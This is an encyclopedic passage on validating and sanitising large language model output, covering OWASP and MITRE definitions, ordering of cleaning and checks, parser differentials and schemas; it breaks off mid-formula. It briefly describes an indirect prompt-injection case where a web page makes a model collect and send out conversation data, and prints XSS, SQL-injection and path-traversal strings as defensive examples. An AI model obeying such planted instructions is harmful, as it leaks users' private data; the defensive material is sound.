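# Validating and sanitising the outputs of large language models

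## What validating and sanitising mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies build these models into other software, such as help desks, programming tools, and assistants that read a person's e-mail and book appointments. The software sends the model a prompt, gets text back, and must then determine whether and how to use it. Validation and sanitisation are the two main ways of handling this text before anything depends on it. Validation checks whether an output meets stated requirements, without changing it. Sanitisation changes an output to remove harmful parts or make them harmless.

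Security engineers developed validation and sanitisation before language models existed, to handle text that strangers typed into web forms, and most of the vocabulary still comes from that work. Standards bodies and vendors often blur the distinction between the two, so a programmer who trusts a product's label can get a pass-or-fail result when they expected cleaned text.

### The same string in different places

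The effect of a string depends on its destination, the program or person that receives it. If a model's reply contains the tag `<script>`, a plain-text e-mail displays the tag as eight characters, but a web browser runs what follows it as code. If an attacker supplied that code, this is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. A semicolon is punctuation to a reader, but a command shell, the program that carries out typed commands, treats it as the end of one command and the start of the next. Databases use the apostrophe to mark where a piece of text begins and ends.

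*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, describes five places where raw model output causes trouble: shells, browsers, database queries, file paths and e-mail templates. The 2026 edition of the list adds two more, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti. The first is terminals, which act on invisible formatting codes known as ANSI escape sequences. The second is some chat windows, which automatically fetch any outside resource that a reply refers to, such as an image, so an attacker can send private data out in the image's address.

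These checks matter mainly because the developer doesn't control the text. Users write the prompts, and OWASP compares passing the output on unchecked to giving users indirect access to whatever the next program can do. Third parties can also influence the output through indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, change what it writes. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a tool to summarise an article on a page the developer may never have seen. The page contains an instruction to collect sensitive details from the conversation, and the model encodes them and sends them to the attacker's server.

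MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of flaw that lead to vulnerabilities. *CWE-1426*, its entry on the output of generative AI, notes that many reported prompt injections look like ordinary injection attacks, except that the hostile text comes from a model and not straight from the attacker. The entry compares them with second-order SQL injection (SQL is the usual language for database queries). In that attack, someone saves a hostile string in a database, and another part of the program later pastes it into a query, trusting it because it came from the company's own records. Text from the company's own model deserves the same suspicion as that stored string, even when there is no attacker, because models also produce broken syntax and false statements without anyone causing them to.

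### A verdict or a new text

Put as mathematics, validation is a function from an output to a verdict, and sanitisation is a function from an output to another output. If X is the set of all strings:

```
validate: X → {accept, reject}
sanitise: X → X
```

The difference matters to whoever writes the surrounding code. Validation leaves the string unchanged and tells the program whether it passed, which protects no one until the program acts on that result. Sanitisation produces a new string but no such result, so an attack can go unnoticed unless someone compares the new string with the original.

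A programmer can build either function from the other, though the result is imperfect. A validator built from a sanitiser accepts a string only if the sanitiser would leave it unchanged. This works tolerably well if the sanitiser deletes script tags, but badly if it rewrites every apostrophe, because the validator then rejects names such as O'Brien. A crude sanitiser built from a validator lets accepted strings through and replaces each rejected one with a stock apology, which is roughly what people see when a chatbot withholds an answer. Both functions usually need more than the string itself. For example, a validator needs the original article to check a summary, and a sanitiser needs information about where the string will be used.

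This narrow sense of validation matches the one in MITRE's *CWE-20*, the catalogue's entry on improper input validation: "checking if an input conforms to expectations without changing it." The definition also applies to a model's output, because that output is the input of whatever program comes next. MITRE notes that some people use "input validation" more loosely, to mean any technique for making input acceptable, including deleting or encoding the dangerous parts. MITRE itself uses the looser sense at one point, when it tells programmers under the heading "Input Validation" to reject input that does not conform to the specification "or transform it into something that does."

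The narrow sense is useful when something breaks. MITRE discourages analysts from filing real vulnerabilities under CWE-20, partly because they often do so when the actual fault lay in how a program transformed its input. Adding a check fixes a program that never checked a value, but another check of the same kind will not help if the program checked the value properly and then pasted it raw into a query.

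Neutralisation is a broader security term that covers validation, filtering, encoding and canonicalisation. MITRE's *CWE-707*, revised in October 2026, also includes measures that neither check text nor clean it. A program can refuse to process untrusted text at all, or it can use what MITRE calls indirect selection, where the model returns, for example, a number from a menu and the program looks up its own trusted value for that number.

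The techniques that change text differ in how much of the original they keep.

| Technique | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Canonicalisation | Converts the different ways of writing the same thing into one standard form | `%3Cb%3E`, as found in web addresses, becomes `<b>` |
| Filtering | Deletes parts that look dangerous or break a rule | `Hello <script>...</script>` becomes `Hello` |
| Encoding, or escaping | Writes characters so that the destination reads them as data and not as commands | `<b>` becomes `&lt;b&gt;`, and a browser then displays the tag instead of obeying it |
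| Redaction | Deletes or masks sensitive details, such as names or account numbers | "Call Ann on 555 0134" becomes "Call [name] on [number]" |
| Rewriting | Produces a new version that leaves out the harm and keeps as much of the rest as possible | A helpful but insulting answer becomes a helpful one |

Canonicalisation differs slightly from the other methods because it makes text uniform and only sometimes makes it harmless. Its main use is to prepare text for a check. The terminology also varies somewhat. MITRE's *CWE-116*, on faulty encoding, notes that some programming languages treat "encoding" and "escaping" as synonyms while others distinguish them, and that JavaScript has a function named "escape" whose stated purpose is encoding.

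A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and values that a structured output may contain, and a program can check an output against it. An output classifier is a model that scores how likely an output is to break a content policy, and the program flags outputs that score above a set threshold. A false positive is an acceptable output that a check flags, and a false negative is an unacceptable output that it passes.

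### Well-formed, correct and safe

An output is well-formed if it has the structure the program expects, correct if its content is right, and safe for a given destination if it does no harm there. An output can meet any two of these requirements and fail the third.

Failures of form are the most familiar. For example, a program needs a structured record with a numeric field for the total, and the model returns "The total is 42 euros." The sentence may be true and harmless, but the program cannot use it.

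Correctness is harder to define with rules. MITRE gives the example of a field that should hold a colour. The word "boat" passes a check that allows only letters, but fails a stricter check against a list of colours. No list of colours catches "blue" as the description of a red car. MITRE lists many properties worth checking, including length, numeric range, agreement between fields, business rules and cryptographic signatures. Such checks can catch some wrong values, such as a negative quantity in a shop's order. In one example, a shop multiplies price by quantity without excluding negative quantities, so an order for fewer than zero items credits the customer's account. But the list does not include whether a value is true of the world, which a program can test only by comparing the output with something outside it.

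Safety comes apart from the other two in MITRE's example of the surname O'Reilly. Say a model extracts the name from a customer's letter, and a program pastes it into a database query:

```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Reilly'
```

The name O'Reilly is correct and passes any sensible check. The database, however, treats the apostrophe as the end of the text and reads the rest as part of the command. O'Reilly causes an error, but an attacker who can choose what follows the apostrophe can add their own command, which is called SQL injection. Rejecting the name turns away a real customer. Deleting the apostrophe may lower the risk, as MITRE says, but then the database records the wrong name. Encoding solves the problem, and the right encoding depends on the destination. In standard SQL, a doubled apostrophe, as in `'O''Reilly'`, stands for a single one inside the text, so the database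 stores the name correctly.

A strict check is sometimes enough without any encoding, provided it permits very little. MITRE notes that if an identification number may contain only the digits 0 to 9, it cannot carry an injection. MITRE also describes a programmer who allows digits and hyphens in a date, so the string `2009-01-09--` passes. Inside an SQL statement, the two hyphens at the end turn the rest of the statement into a comment, possibly including a security condition. On a web page, the same string is just a badly formatted date. Language models mostly produce free-form text, which needs far more characters than digits and hyphens, so checking characters is not enough on its own for most model output.

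Model output also goes to human readers. Some of it, such as a stranger's telephone number or instructions for making a weapon, is unfit to show them even if a browser or database can process it safely, and encoding does not change that. The requirement in CWE-1426 therefore covers the developer's "security, content, or privacy policy", which is much broader than protection against injection.

Encoding also does little when the whole output is a command. OWASP describes a chat feature that turns plain-language requests into database queries, and a user who asks it to delete every table. The resulting query is well-formed, does what the user asked, and contains no stray data for encoding to mark. To prevent the deletion, the system has to check what the query would do and refuse to run it.

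### How frameworks and products use the words

Google's *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework, lists recommended defences for AI systems. One of them, "Output Validation and Sanitization", is to "block, nullify, or sanitize insecure output" before it reaches applications, extensions or users. Blocking follows from a verdict, sanitising changes the text, and nullifying could be either. Google maps the control to four risks: prompt injection, rogue actions, disclosure of sensitive data and inferred sensitive data. Oddly, "Insecure Model Output" is not among them; on that page it appears by name only beside adversarial training and testing. Grouping validation and sanitisation is defensible in a checklist, since both happen at the same point in a program, but a team could satisfy the control with validation alone and still send the name O'Reilly to its database with the apostrophe unescaped.

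CWE-1426 has the opposite problem. It is titled "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", and MITRE says it covers only validation. Analysts should file missing encoding under CWE-116, and output that goes straight into a component that executes code under CWE-94. Yet the catalogue places the entry directly beneath the broader category "Improper Neutralization". Its only real-world example is a ChatGPT interface that allowed cross-site scripting because it did not properly "sanitize" or validate the model's output, a fault that programmers usually fix with encoding. MITRE warns that the entry may change and discourages people from filing vulnerabilities under it, but GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists three. One is a November 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code that let an attacker bypass a security feature.

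Model Armor, a Google Cloud service that screens prompts and responses, is probably the most confusing case for a working programmer, because its screening operation has "sanitize" in its name. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* documents what the operation returns. The main field is either MATCH_FOUND or NO_MATCH_FOUND, depending on whether any filter (for hate speech, malicious links, prompt injection and so on) matched the text. Under the narrow definition, this is validation. The filter for sensitive data may also report what it found or return a de-identified version of the text, and the latter is sanitisation. A further field records whether the filters ran, so a result can be "no match" even when some filters failed or did not run, a case that accept and reject alone do not cover.

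Apigee, Google's gateway for traffic between programs, uses the same naming. Google Cloud's *SanitizeModelResponse policy* describes protection "by sanitizing responses", but the policy has Model Armor evaluate the response and raises an error if there is a match. The error stops the exchange by default, but a setting lets it continue. A developer would be wrong to choose that setting on the assumption that "sanitised" text must be clean.

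The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's public guidance, *Insecure output handling*, lists encoding separately from validation and sanitisation, although encoding is one of the most common ways to sanitise.

### Unsafe handling and wrong answers

OWASP instead distinguishes roughly between whether an output is safe and whether it is correct. It defines improper output handling as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's outputs before they pass to other components and systems. It uses "overreliance" for the broader concern that people depend too much on outputs being accurate and appropriate. The two had separate entries in the 2023–24 list, where *LLM02* was titled "Insecure Output Handling" and overreliance meant a model presenting erroneous information authoritatively. In the 2025 and 2026 lists, the entry for false output is titled "Misinformation".

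Even someone who mainly wants correct answers needs to guard against improper output handling, because defences against false statements don't prevent it, and defences against it don't prevent false statements. Encoding a false sentence doesn't make it true, and a surname that a fact-checker has confirmed still breaks the query.

The two problems also overlap when a model's output triggers actions in other software. Invicti reports that, for the 2026 list, OWASP compared its usual vote of practitioners with 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Misinformation showed the widest gap on the list, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. With the vote weighted at three quarters and the incidents at one quarter, misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, while improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP had widened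 its scope. These rankings deserve some caution, because incident records reflect which problems get past defences and are reported as much as the underlying danger. On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, which Invicti attributes to good defences.

The explanation for the rise of misinformation is persuasive nonetheless, that when an output drives a tool call, a wrong answer leads to a wrong action. Invicti gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket about it. The ticket contains no text that could harm the ticketing system, but an engineer spends three hours looking for a vulnerability that does not exist.

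A factual error can create a security hole when a model invents a software package. Programmers install packages by name, and models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. The install command is well-formed and contains no injection, and at first it fails. If an attacker publishes malware under the invented name, the same command installs it, and a check that the package exists will pass. OWASP includes this under improper output handling, though the initial fault is a factual error.

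## Why a check often depends on cleaning first

The result of a check applies only to the exact string that the program checked. If the program then changes the string, the destination receives unchecked text. Suppose a program runs a check V on the model's output s, then applies a cleaning function T and delivers T(s). V may reject T(s) even though it accepted s.

If a program checks a text before cleaning it, the cleaning can make an acceptable text unacceptable and let an attack through. The check can also reject an answer that cleaning would have made acceptable. Security catalogues deal mostly with attacks, but people who build software on language models probably lose good answers more often, for example when a parser rejects correct data because of extra text around it.

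### Checks that run too early

MITRE's *CWE-179*, the catalogue's entry on early validation, gives the example of a script that creates a folder inside a user's directory and makes the user its owner. In a file path, two dots mean the folder one level up, so the script rejects any name that contains `..`. It then deletes every tilde, because other scripts use the tilde to recognise user directories. An attacker can submit `.~.`, which passes the check and becomes `..` when the tilde disappears. If a user called Ann asks for a folder named `/.~./shared`, the steps are:

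```
name requested          /.~./shared
contains ".."?          no, so the check passes
after deleting "~"      /../shared
full path               /users/ann/../shared
folder created          /users/shared
```

Ann now owns a folder outside her own directory. If the filter runs before the check, it produces `/../shared` and the check rejects it. Each step does what the programmer intended, so a reviewer who reads them separately may well approve both. MITRE expects such mistakes to become more frequent as secure programming spreads, because they usually come from badly implemented defences.

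The entry has two variants, named after the step that wrongly follows the check. MITRE's *CWE-181* covers programs that validate before filtering, as the tilde script does, and describes the category as "probably under-studied". MITRE's *CWE-180* covers programs that validate before canonicalising. In its example, a program accepts a path only if it starts with `/safe_dir/`, and then gets the path's standard form from the operating system. The path `/safe_dir/../` passes, but its standard form is `/`, the top of the file system. The corrected program gets the standard form first and then checks that it starts with `/safe_dir/`.

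Radical Notion's page on *CWE-180* lists 45 published vulnerabilities, including 39 recorded so far in 2026 and three in 2025. Such a steep rise probably reflects changes in how analysts find and label flaws more than changes in how programmers write code.

Decoding a text twice causes similar trouble. In web addresses, `%2E` stands for a full stop, `%2F` for a slash and `%25` for the percent sign. A program that decodes `%252E%252E%252F` once gets `%2E%2E%2F`, finds no `../` and lets the text pass. If a later component decodes it again, the result is `../`. MITRE tells programmers to decode before they check and never to decode the same input twice. It also suggests canonicalising repeatedly until the text stops changing, but warns that this can alter text that legitimately contains encoded characters. For example, a chatbot explaining HTML might write "type `&lt;` to show `<`", which repeated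 decoding would turn into "type `<` to show `<`".

### When an early check is still valid

Whether an early check is valid depends on T. Write A for the set of texts that V accepts. Three properties of T matter:

```
preservation:   if s is in A, then T(s) is in A
guarantee:      for every s, T(s) is in A
idempotence:    for every s, T(T(s)) = T(s)
```

If the cleaning step T has the preservation property, any text that passes the check before cleaning also passes after it. Deleting tildes does not preserve the absence of `..`, because it can join two dots that a tilde separated. Replacing each tilde with an underscore does preserve it, because every other character stays in place, so no new pair of dots can form.

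Even widely used defences have lacked this property. Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues mention in *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK* that Internet Explorer's filter against cross-site scripting turned some web pages without JavaScript, the language browsers run, into pages with valid JavaScript.

If the cleaning function T always produces output that passes the check V, the program can skip V or keep it only to catch bugs in T. For example, a function that deletes everything except the digits 0 to 9 always returns a string with no other characters. But the guarantee covers only what V tests. Given "2 or 3 tablets", this function returns "23", which is well-formed but would be a dangerous dose.

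Hooimeijer and colleagues built a programming language, BEK, whose tools can test such properties for every possible input. The tools translate a sanitiser into a simple machine that reads and writes characters, then work backwards from an attack string to find out whether any input could produce it. The team tested seven versions of a function that encodes text for HTML, four from internal sources and three from hired freelancers. None could produce any of the sampled attack strings meant for the body of a web page. For attacks placed inside a tag's attribute, such as the address of a link, one version excluded every string and the others each excluded 93.5%. A function can therefore block all the sampled attacks on one part of a page but not those on another, and these results don't cover attacks outside the sample.

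Idempotence means that applying T a second time changes nothing more. A function that goes through a text once and deletes each "ab" lacks this property. Given "aabb", it deletes the two letters in the middle, and the outer two close up to form a new "ab":

```
T("aabb") = "ab"
T("ab")   = ""
```

A filter that deletes unsafe text can create new unsafe text when the remaining pieces join up. MITRE's *CWE-182* lists a cross-site scripting defence that stripped a script tag nested inside another one, and a file path filter that reduced `.../...//` to `../`, which is also the result of deleting `../` in a single pass. Repeating the deletion until nothing changes fixes the problem, and the loop always ends because each deletion shortens the text.

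Idempotence matters for validation when a programmer builds the validator from the sanitiser, as described earlier. A is then the set of texts that T leaves unchanged, and T's output is always acceptable exactly when T is idempotent. For other checks, idempotence isn't enough. Deleting tildes is idempotent, since none remain after one pass, but it can still turn `.~.` into `..`.

Hooimeijer and colleagues tested 24 string-handling programs and found that 19 were idempotent. However, 17 of those 19 were filters from one product, Internet Explorer 8, and only two of the other seven programs were idempotent.

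When a program uses several cleaning functions, their order can change the result. Two functions commute if either order gives the same result, and the seven HTML encoders did so in only 12 of 42 comparisons. This matters in practice because the researchers had earlier found that a large web application often applied the same sanitiser twice and ran different sanitisers in varying orders.

### Why encoding comes after the check

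Encoding also changes the text, yet programs should normally encode after they validate. The reason is that the destination reverses the change. Let E be the encoding function and D the decoding that the destination performs:

```
the program checks       s
the program sends        E(s)
the destination uses     D(E(s)) = s
```

The destination ends up with the value that V accepted. It cannot reverse a filter in this way. A filter that removes tildes turns both `a~b` and `ab` into `ab`, so the destination cannot recover the text that the program checked.

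A check on encoded text can easily give the wrong answer. For example, O'Reilly is often encoded for a web page as `O&#39;Reilly`, which a rule that permits only letters and apostrophes rejects. Security tests can make the same mistake. *Towards More Security in Data Exchange* (2015) describes a web application built with matching encoders and decoders, generated automatically from one grammar. Testing flagged two values as attacks, but both were correctly encoded, and the browser displayed them without running them.

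The argument holds only if the destination undoes the encoding exactly once. If a program encodes `&` twice, it becomes `&amp;amp;`, and a reader sees `&amp;` on the page, which is ugly but harmless. In a more serious case from MITRE's list, a database dropped an extra character whenever it found one it could not convert. The dropped character could be the one that marked an apostrophe as data, which allowed SQL injection.

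All seven HTML encoders in the BEK study were also irreversible, so the input cannot always be recovered from the output, and D(E(s)) = s may fail for unusual inputs. Strictly, the program needs only the weaker condition that V would accept whatever text the destination recovers.

Some destinations decode text in layers, and the program has to encode it in the reverse order. When text sits inside a click handler on a web page, the browser first undoes the HTML encoding and then reads the result as JavaScript, so the program should encode for JavaScript first and HTML second. If a script instead holds the text as a JavaScript string and later inserts it into the page as HTML, the browser decodes in the opposite order, so the program should encode for HTML first and JavaScript second.

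This probably explains why two studies appear to conflict. Hooimeijer and colleagues report that JavaScript escaping followed by HTML escaping left a Google template system open to certain attacks, and that the opposite order stopped them. *Using Unit Testing to Detect Sanitization Flaws* (2018) describes a case in which HTML escaping came first and the JavaScript escaping after it had no effect.

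A few requirements apply to the encoded text itself, so the program has to check them after encoding. Suppose the program may send at most 500 characters per message. A reply of 200 ampersands would pass a check made before encoding, but each `&` becomes `&amp;`, so the program would send 1,000 characters.

### The usual order

Together these points give the usual sequence for a text on its way to a destination:

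1. Decode and canonicalise.
2. Filter or rewrite.
3. Validate.
4. Encode for the destination.

Decoding comes first because a filter that deletes `<script>` will miss `%3Cscript%3E`. Validation comes after all permanent changes. Encoding comes last because any later edit could break the encoding that keeps data separate from commands.

The surname O'Reilly shows all four steps. Say a model copies it out of a web address, with the apostrophe still in percent form and an invisible character, the zero-width space, at the end:

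```
model's output        O%27Reilly%E2%80%8B
decode                O'Reilly, followed by a zero-width space
filter                O'Reilly
validate              letters and apostrophes only, so accept
encode for SQL        O''Reilly
database stores       O'Reilly
```

A program that validated a percent-encoded name before decoding it would reject a correct name because of its percent signs. If the program instead escaped the name for a query before decoding it, it would find no apostrophe to double, and the later decoding would put a bare apostrophe into the query.

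Cleaning and then checking applies to the complete text. MITRE advises validating data after a program has combined it from several sources, because parts that pass separately can break a rule once joined. The same is true of a chatbot's reply that arrives in pieces. If one piece ends in `<scr` and the next starts with `ipt>`, checking each piece separately misses the script tag they form on the page.

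If a second model rewrites the text, its output is as unpredictable as the first model's and needs the same decoding and checking.

A check before cleaning can still help detect attacks, because cleaning may remove the evidence. It therefore makes sense for a program to search the raw output for known attack patterns and log any matches. The decision to deliver the text should rest on the check after cleaning.

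### Cleaning up what a model writes

Model output often contains one format inside another. For example, a program may ask for a record in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the model may wrap it in a code fence. A code fence is a pair of lines of three backticks that marks a block of code in Markdown, the notation most chatbots use for formatting. A JSON parser rejects the backticks, so a check on the raw output fails even if the record inside is valid.

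Removing the fence first solves this if the program removes only the outermost pair. If a field in the record itself contains three backticks, a carelessly written pattern stops there and cuts off the rest of the record. Other repairs involve more guesswork, so rejecting the output may be better.

The order also matters for JSON, which can encode characters as escape sequences. Inside a JSON string, `\u003c` stands for `<`, so a search of the raw text for `<script>` misses `\u003cscript\u003e`, which the parser then turns into a real tag. The program should parse the record first and then check its values.

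Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems, adds many ways to write text that looks the same. It defines several standard forms, and which one is used affects what a check can find. *CWE-180*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), uses the example of ONE DOT LEADER, a character that looks like a full stop. The NFC form leaves it unchanged, while NFKC converts it into an ordinary full stop. NFKC also converts the wide slash used in East Asian text into an ordinary slash.

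In the guide's faulty example, a program searches for suspicious paths in the raw text and applies NFKC only when it writes to its log. An attacker who uses the look-alike dots and slashes gets past the search. The corrected program applies NFKC before searching.

NFKC does not remove zero-width spaces, so a program has to delete them separately. A zero-width space in the middle of "password" hides the word from a simple search, but a reader sees nothing unusual. Unicode also has a block of invisible characters that mirror the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, so a reply can carry a hidden message. Deleting every invisible character would damage some text, because Persian spelling uses one of them and another joins several emoji into a single picture.

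Deleting characters can create a new problem. OpenSSF gives the example `<script生>`, which is not a script tag. If a program strips characters outside the basic Latin set, the string becomes `<script>`, so the check for tags has to run after the stripping.

Look-alike letters from different alphabets need different treatment. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look the same in most typefaces, but NFKC keeps them apart because they are different letters. Converting one into the other would corrupt any Russian text the model writes. A program can instead make a temporary copy in which look-alikes share one form, search the copy for forbidden words or imitated brand names, and deliver the original. Usually a program sends the same text it checked, but checking a copy makes sense here because a person will read the output, and the copy is closer to what that person sees than the original character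 codes are.

Markdown creates a different difficulty, since it becomes HTML only when the chat window displays it. Consider a link written like this:

```
[Open the report](javascript&#58;f())
```

The Markdown link `[click](javascript&#58;f())` contains no HTML tag, and a search for `javascript:` misses it because the colon is encoded as `&#58;`. A typical Markdown converter decodes the colon and produces a link that runs `f()` when clicked, unless the converter or the browser blocks such links. A Markdown image can also trigger a request to an attacker's server, which is the route for stolen data that Invicti described. It is therefore better to convert the Markdown first and then clean the resulting HTML, usually with an allowlist of permitted tags, than to check the Markdown source.

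Encoding the Markdown before conversion doesn't help much either. The dangerous link has no angle brackets to encode, and in code samples readers would see `&lt;` where the model wrote `<`.

### Checks without cleaning, and cleaning without certainty

Some checks need no cleaning. A program that accepts only the digits 0 to 9, as with the identification number mentioned earlier, passes on exactly the text it checked. The check must match only those ten characters, though. In Python, the usual pattern for "a digit" also matches digits from Arabic, Hindi and other scripts, which the next program may not expect.

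The same approach works for richer formats if the program rejects any text that is not already in standard form. This produces more false positives but avoids the risk that cleaning creates something new. So the general rule, which is narrower than "always clean first", is that a program should check a text after changing it if nothing later reverses the change, unless the change is known to preserve or guarantee what the check tests.

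Cleaning also depends on a kind of checking. A filter must find a script tag before deleting it, and a redaction tool must recognise a name before masking it. Anything the detector misses stays in the text, and a final check that uses the same detector will miss it again.

Running the same detector again after a deletion still has some use, since it catches harmful text that the deletion created. Deleting "ab" from "aabb", for instance, leaves another "ab". To catch harmful text that the detector misses, the final check has to use a different method. For example, after a filter has removed known dangerous tags, the check can reject any output with a tag that isn't on a short permitted list.

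### When the checker and the destination disagree

Even the correct order fails if the checker and the destination interpret the same characters differently. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, call this a parser differential. A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of a text.

One older example concerns an online shop program that returned a file only if its name ended in "html". An attacker asked for a system file and added `%00.html` to the name. The code `%00` stands for a character that some software treats as the end of a string. The check covered the whole name and found the right ending, but the function that opened the file stopped reading the name at `%00`, so the program returned the system file.

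Android once used one parser to verify an app's contents and another to extract them. The verifier misread a large length value as a negative number and started reading at the wrong position. An attacker could therefore put harmless data for verification and malicious data for installation in the same file.

A similar problem can occur in JSON, which allows two fields to have the same name. Suppose a model returns a payment record with two "amount" fields, the first set to 5 and the second to 5,000. If the checker keeps the first and the payment system keeps the second, the checker approves a payment of 5 but the system pays 5,000.

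HTML is particularly prone to this because browsers repair faulty markup instead of rejecting it. A sanitiser typically parses the HTML into a tree, removes forbidden parts and writes the tree out as text, which the browser then parses again. *mXSS Attacks*, an early paper on the subject, described seven kinds of attack, six of them previously unknown, in which markup is harmless when sent but becomes dangerous when the browser processes it.

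Klein and Johns, in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024), studied how much server-side sanitisers and browsers differ in how they parse HTML. They generated HTML fragments that are hard to parse, ran them through 11 sanitisers in five programming languages, and loaded the results in the major browsers. Every sanitiser had parsing faults, and the researchers automatically bypassed all but two.

One of their examples shows the mechanism:

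```
<math> <iframe> <img src=x onerror=f()>
```

The image does not exist, so a browser that treats `<img>` as a real tag runs `f()`. Browsers normally treat everything inside an `<iframe>` as plain text. A sanitiser that applies this rule finds only text and lets it through, even if it is set to remove all images. But inside `<math>`, which holds formulas, the browser gives `<iframe>` no special meaning. When the browser reaches `<img>`, it closes the formula, creates a real image and runs `f()`.

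Some sanitisers made harmless input dangerous. DOMPurify, a popular sanitiser, relied on a separate parser when it ran on a server. With version 19 of that parser, DOMPurify took an image tag that was safely encoded as text and returned it decoded and ready to run, so it did not preserve acceptability in the sense used earlier. Version 20 of the parser fixed the fault, but site operators had to install it themselves because updating DOMPurify did not update the parser.

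Klein and Johns' results only partly support a more accurate parser as the remedy. They scored how closely each sanitiser's tree matched the browsers', with 1.0 for a perfect match. The sanitiser with the highest score, about 0.94 in most tests, could still be bypassed under relaxed settings. The two that resisted every attack, loofah and sanitize-html, scored only about 0.2 and 0.4. Unlike the others, these two kept existing encodings in place and encoded everything they parsed as text. If such a sanitiser wrongly parses a tag as text, the browser receives it as text too. Klein and Johns calculate that encoding text and attribute values in this way would have stopped all but two of the bypasses they found. Resisting one set of generated attacks does not prove that loofah and sanitize-html are safe, but encoding looks more worthwhile than pursuing a perfect parser.

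Perfect cleaning may be impossible on a server, because browsers interpret some markup differently. Klein and Johns found markup that Chrome treated as text and Firefox treated as a live image. A server that sends the same cleaned text to everyone has to allow for both behaviours, which usually means deleting some harmless content.

Programmers also cannot always prove that two parsers agree. Ali and Smith note that for some classes of formal language, no procedure can decide in every case whether two grammars describe the same language. Such procedures exist for a simpler class, the deterministic context-free languages, and some researchers recommend designing data formats within that class.

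A more practical solution is to parse the text only once. A program that has parsed and checked a JSON record can pass on the resulting values, or write a fresh record from them, instead of forwarding the model's original string. In the payment example, the only amount in the fresh record is the one that passed the check. MITRE recommends a related design that puts a separate parsing layer between raw input and the rest of the program.

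Browser makers have adopted the same idea for HTML. Frederik Braun, who works on Firefox security, originally wanted to build in a function that takes a string and returns a clean one. Braun explains in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* (2025) that the plan changed because the page would parse the returned string again, possibly in a different context, and could get a different result. The new function, `setHTML()`, parses the text once, in the place where it will appear on the page, removes what is unsafe and inserts the rest directly instead of returning a string. According to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026), Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the standard version.

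A sanitiser that returns no string also prevents a common mistake that SonarSource's *mXSS Explained* calls desanitisation, in which an application edits the sanitised output before sending it on. A chat program might do this by turning web addresses into links after cleaning the reply. Even a small edit can change how the browser parses the markup.

Server programs can only send text, so they cannot give the browser a finished tree. If a reply needs no formatting, they can avoid the problem by encoding all of it, which leaves no markup for the browser to interpret. If it does need formatting, they can send the raw text as data and let `setHTML()` clean it in the browser, or they can clean it on the server, with the risk that some browser may interpret the result differently.

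## Checking form and correctness

After cleaning a model's output, a program can run several kinds of check on it, which vary widely in the time and resources they need. Parsing takes almost no time and needs only the output. Testing a factual claim may require a search, a second model and a person's judgement. Programs therefore usually start with the quick, simple checks and run the more demanding ones only on outputs that pass.

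| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The output | The text is valid JSON, Python or another format | Whether it has the right fields |
| Schema | The output and a schema | The fields, types and values are permitted ones | Whether the values are right |
| Ranges and consistency | The parsed record | Numbers are plausible and fields agree | Errors that fit together |
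| Application rules | The record and the company's own data | The company permits the action | Whether anyone asked for it |
| Existence | A name and a registry | Something has that name | Whether it is the right thing, or safe |
| Source support | A claim and a source | The source backs the claim | Whether the source is right |
| Tests | Code and sample inputs | The code works on those inputs | All other inputs |
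| Proofs | A formal statement and its proof | The statement holds in every case it covers | Whether it is the statement someone wanted |

### Parsing and schemas

A parser either builds a structure out of the text or reports an error. A pass means little on its own, since the number `42` and the empty record `{}` are both valid JSON. A schema narrows this down. Suppose a shop uses a model to read customers' e-mails and write refund orders. Its schema requires these four fields and permits no others:

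```
order_id       text, exactly five digits
customer_id    text, exactly four digits
amount_cents   whole number, at least 1
reason         "damaged", "late" or "lost"
```

Programmers usually write such schemas in JSON Schema, a standard notation whose defaults are more lenient than they might expect. A field is optional unless the schema lists it as required, and a record may contain extra fields unless the schema forbids them. Many validators also ignore rules about text formats, such as dates, unless the programmer turns on format checking.

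OWASP treats the schema check as a basic requirement in its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a list of requirements for testing AI systems. The Japanese edition of the chapter *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance* has four requirements on output format. At level 1, the lowest of three levels, the application must validate all model output against a strict schema and reject what does not match, it must use length limits or stop sequences to cut generation off, and the components that process the output must treat it as untrusted. At level 2, the system must also log the specific type of error when it rejects an output for its format. Applying a schema to all output makes sense when another program will read it, but for a chat reply a schema can specify little more than that the reply is text.

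Many developers never ask for structured output. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) list "No Structured Output" among nine poor coding practices in software that calls language models. They scanned 692 open-source projects and found at least one of the nine practices in 73.5% of them.

### Constrained decoding

A program can check a model's output against a schema after the model finishes, or prevent the model from breaking the schema as it writes. The second approach, constrained decoding, relies on how models produce text. A model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities.

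For constrained decoding, a tool first translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines exactly which texts are valid. Then it repeats four steps:

1. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token.
2. The tool works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
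4. It picks a token from the rescaled probabilities and adds it to the text.

The loop stops when the tool picks the token that marks the end, which the grammar permits only when the text is complete. If *s* is the text so far, *t* a possible next token and *p* the model's own probability, the rescaled probability *q* is:

```
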